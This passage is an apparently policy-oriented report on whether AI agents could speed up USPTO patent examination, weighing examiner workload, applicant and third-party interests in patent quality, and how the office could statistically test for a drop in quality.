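The union has told GAO that the current workload may not be sustainable. An agent that saved time would partly address that concern, but only if the office let examiners keep some of the time saved. The focus groups suggest that examiners would want enough paid time to finish a proper search. Examiners have also learned to be skeptical of new tools. In the office's 2023 surveys, they said the AI tools they had at the time made examination take longer.

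Applicants have different priorities. A start-up that needs a patent to attract investors may care most about getting one quickly. But one inventor group told GAO it was worried about how many patents the appeal board overturns, since investors may hesitate if a patent might not survive a challenge. In the office's surveys, applicants seem content with both speed and quality, and the USPTO reported that 82% of customers in fiscal 2025 trusted it to grant patents and register trademarks according to the law.

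Companies that might be affected by other people's patents have a stronger interest in careful examination, but the office surveys applicants only about their own applications. Patent Progress' *GAO report confirms systemic patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025) takes these companies' side, arguing that the office's incentives, such as bonuses for output, do not minimize the number of invalid patents. A tackle company that has to stop selling its lighted lures because of a bad patent does not benefit from the office granting that patent a year sooner.

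The office could find out whether faster work with agents makes patents worse. Its quality reviewers found 1,984 office actions noncompliant in fiscal 2023, 16% of those they checked, which suggests they review about 12,000 a year. To detect a drop in overall compliance from 84% to 80%, they would need to review roughly 1,400 office actions by examiners with agents and 1,400 by examiners without them. The office could do that within a year with its current reviewers, before it changes anyone's hours.
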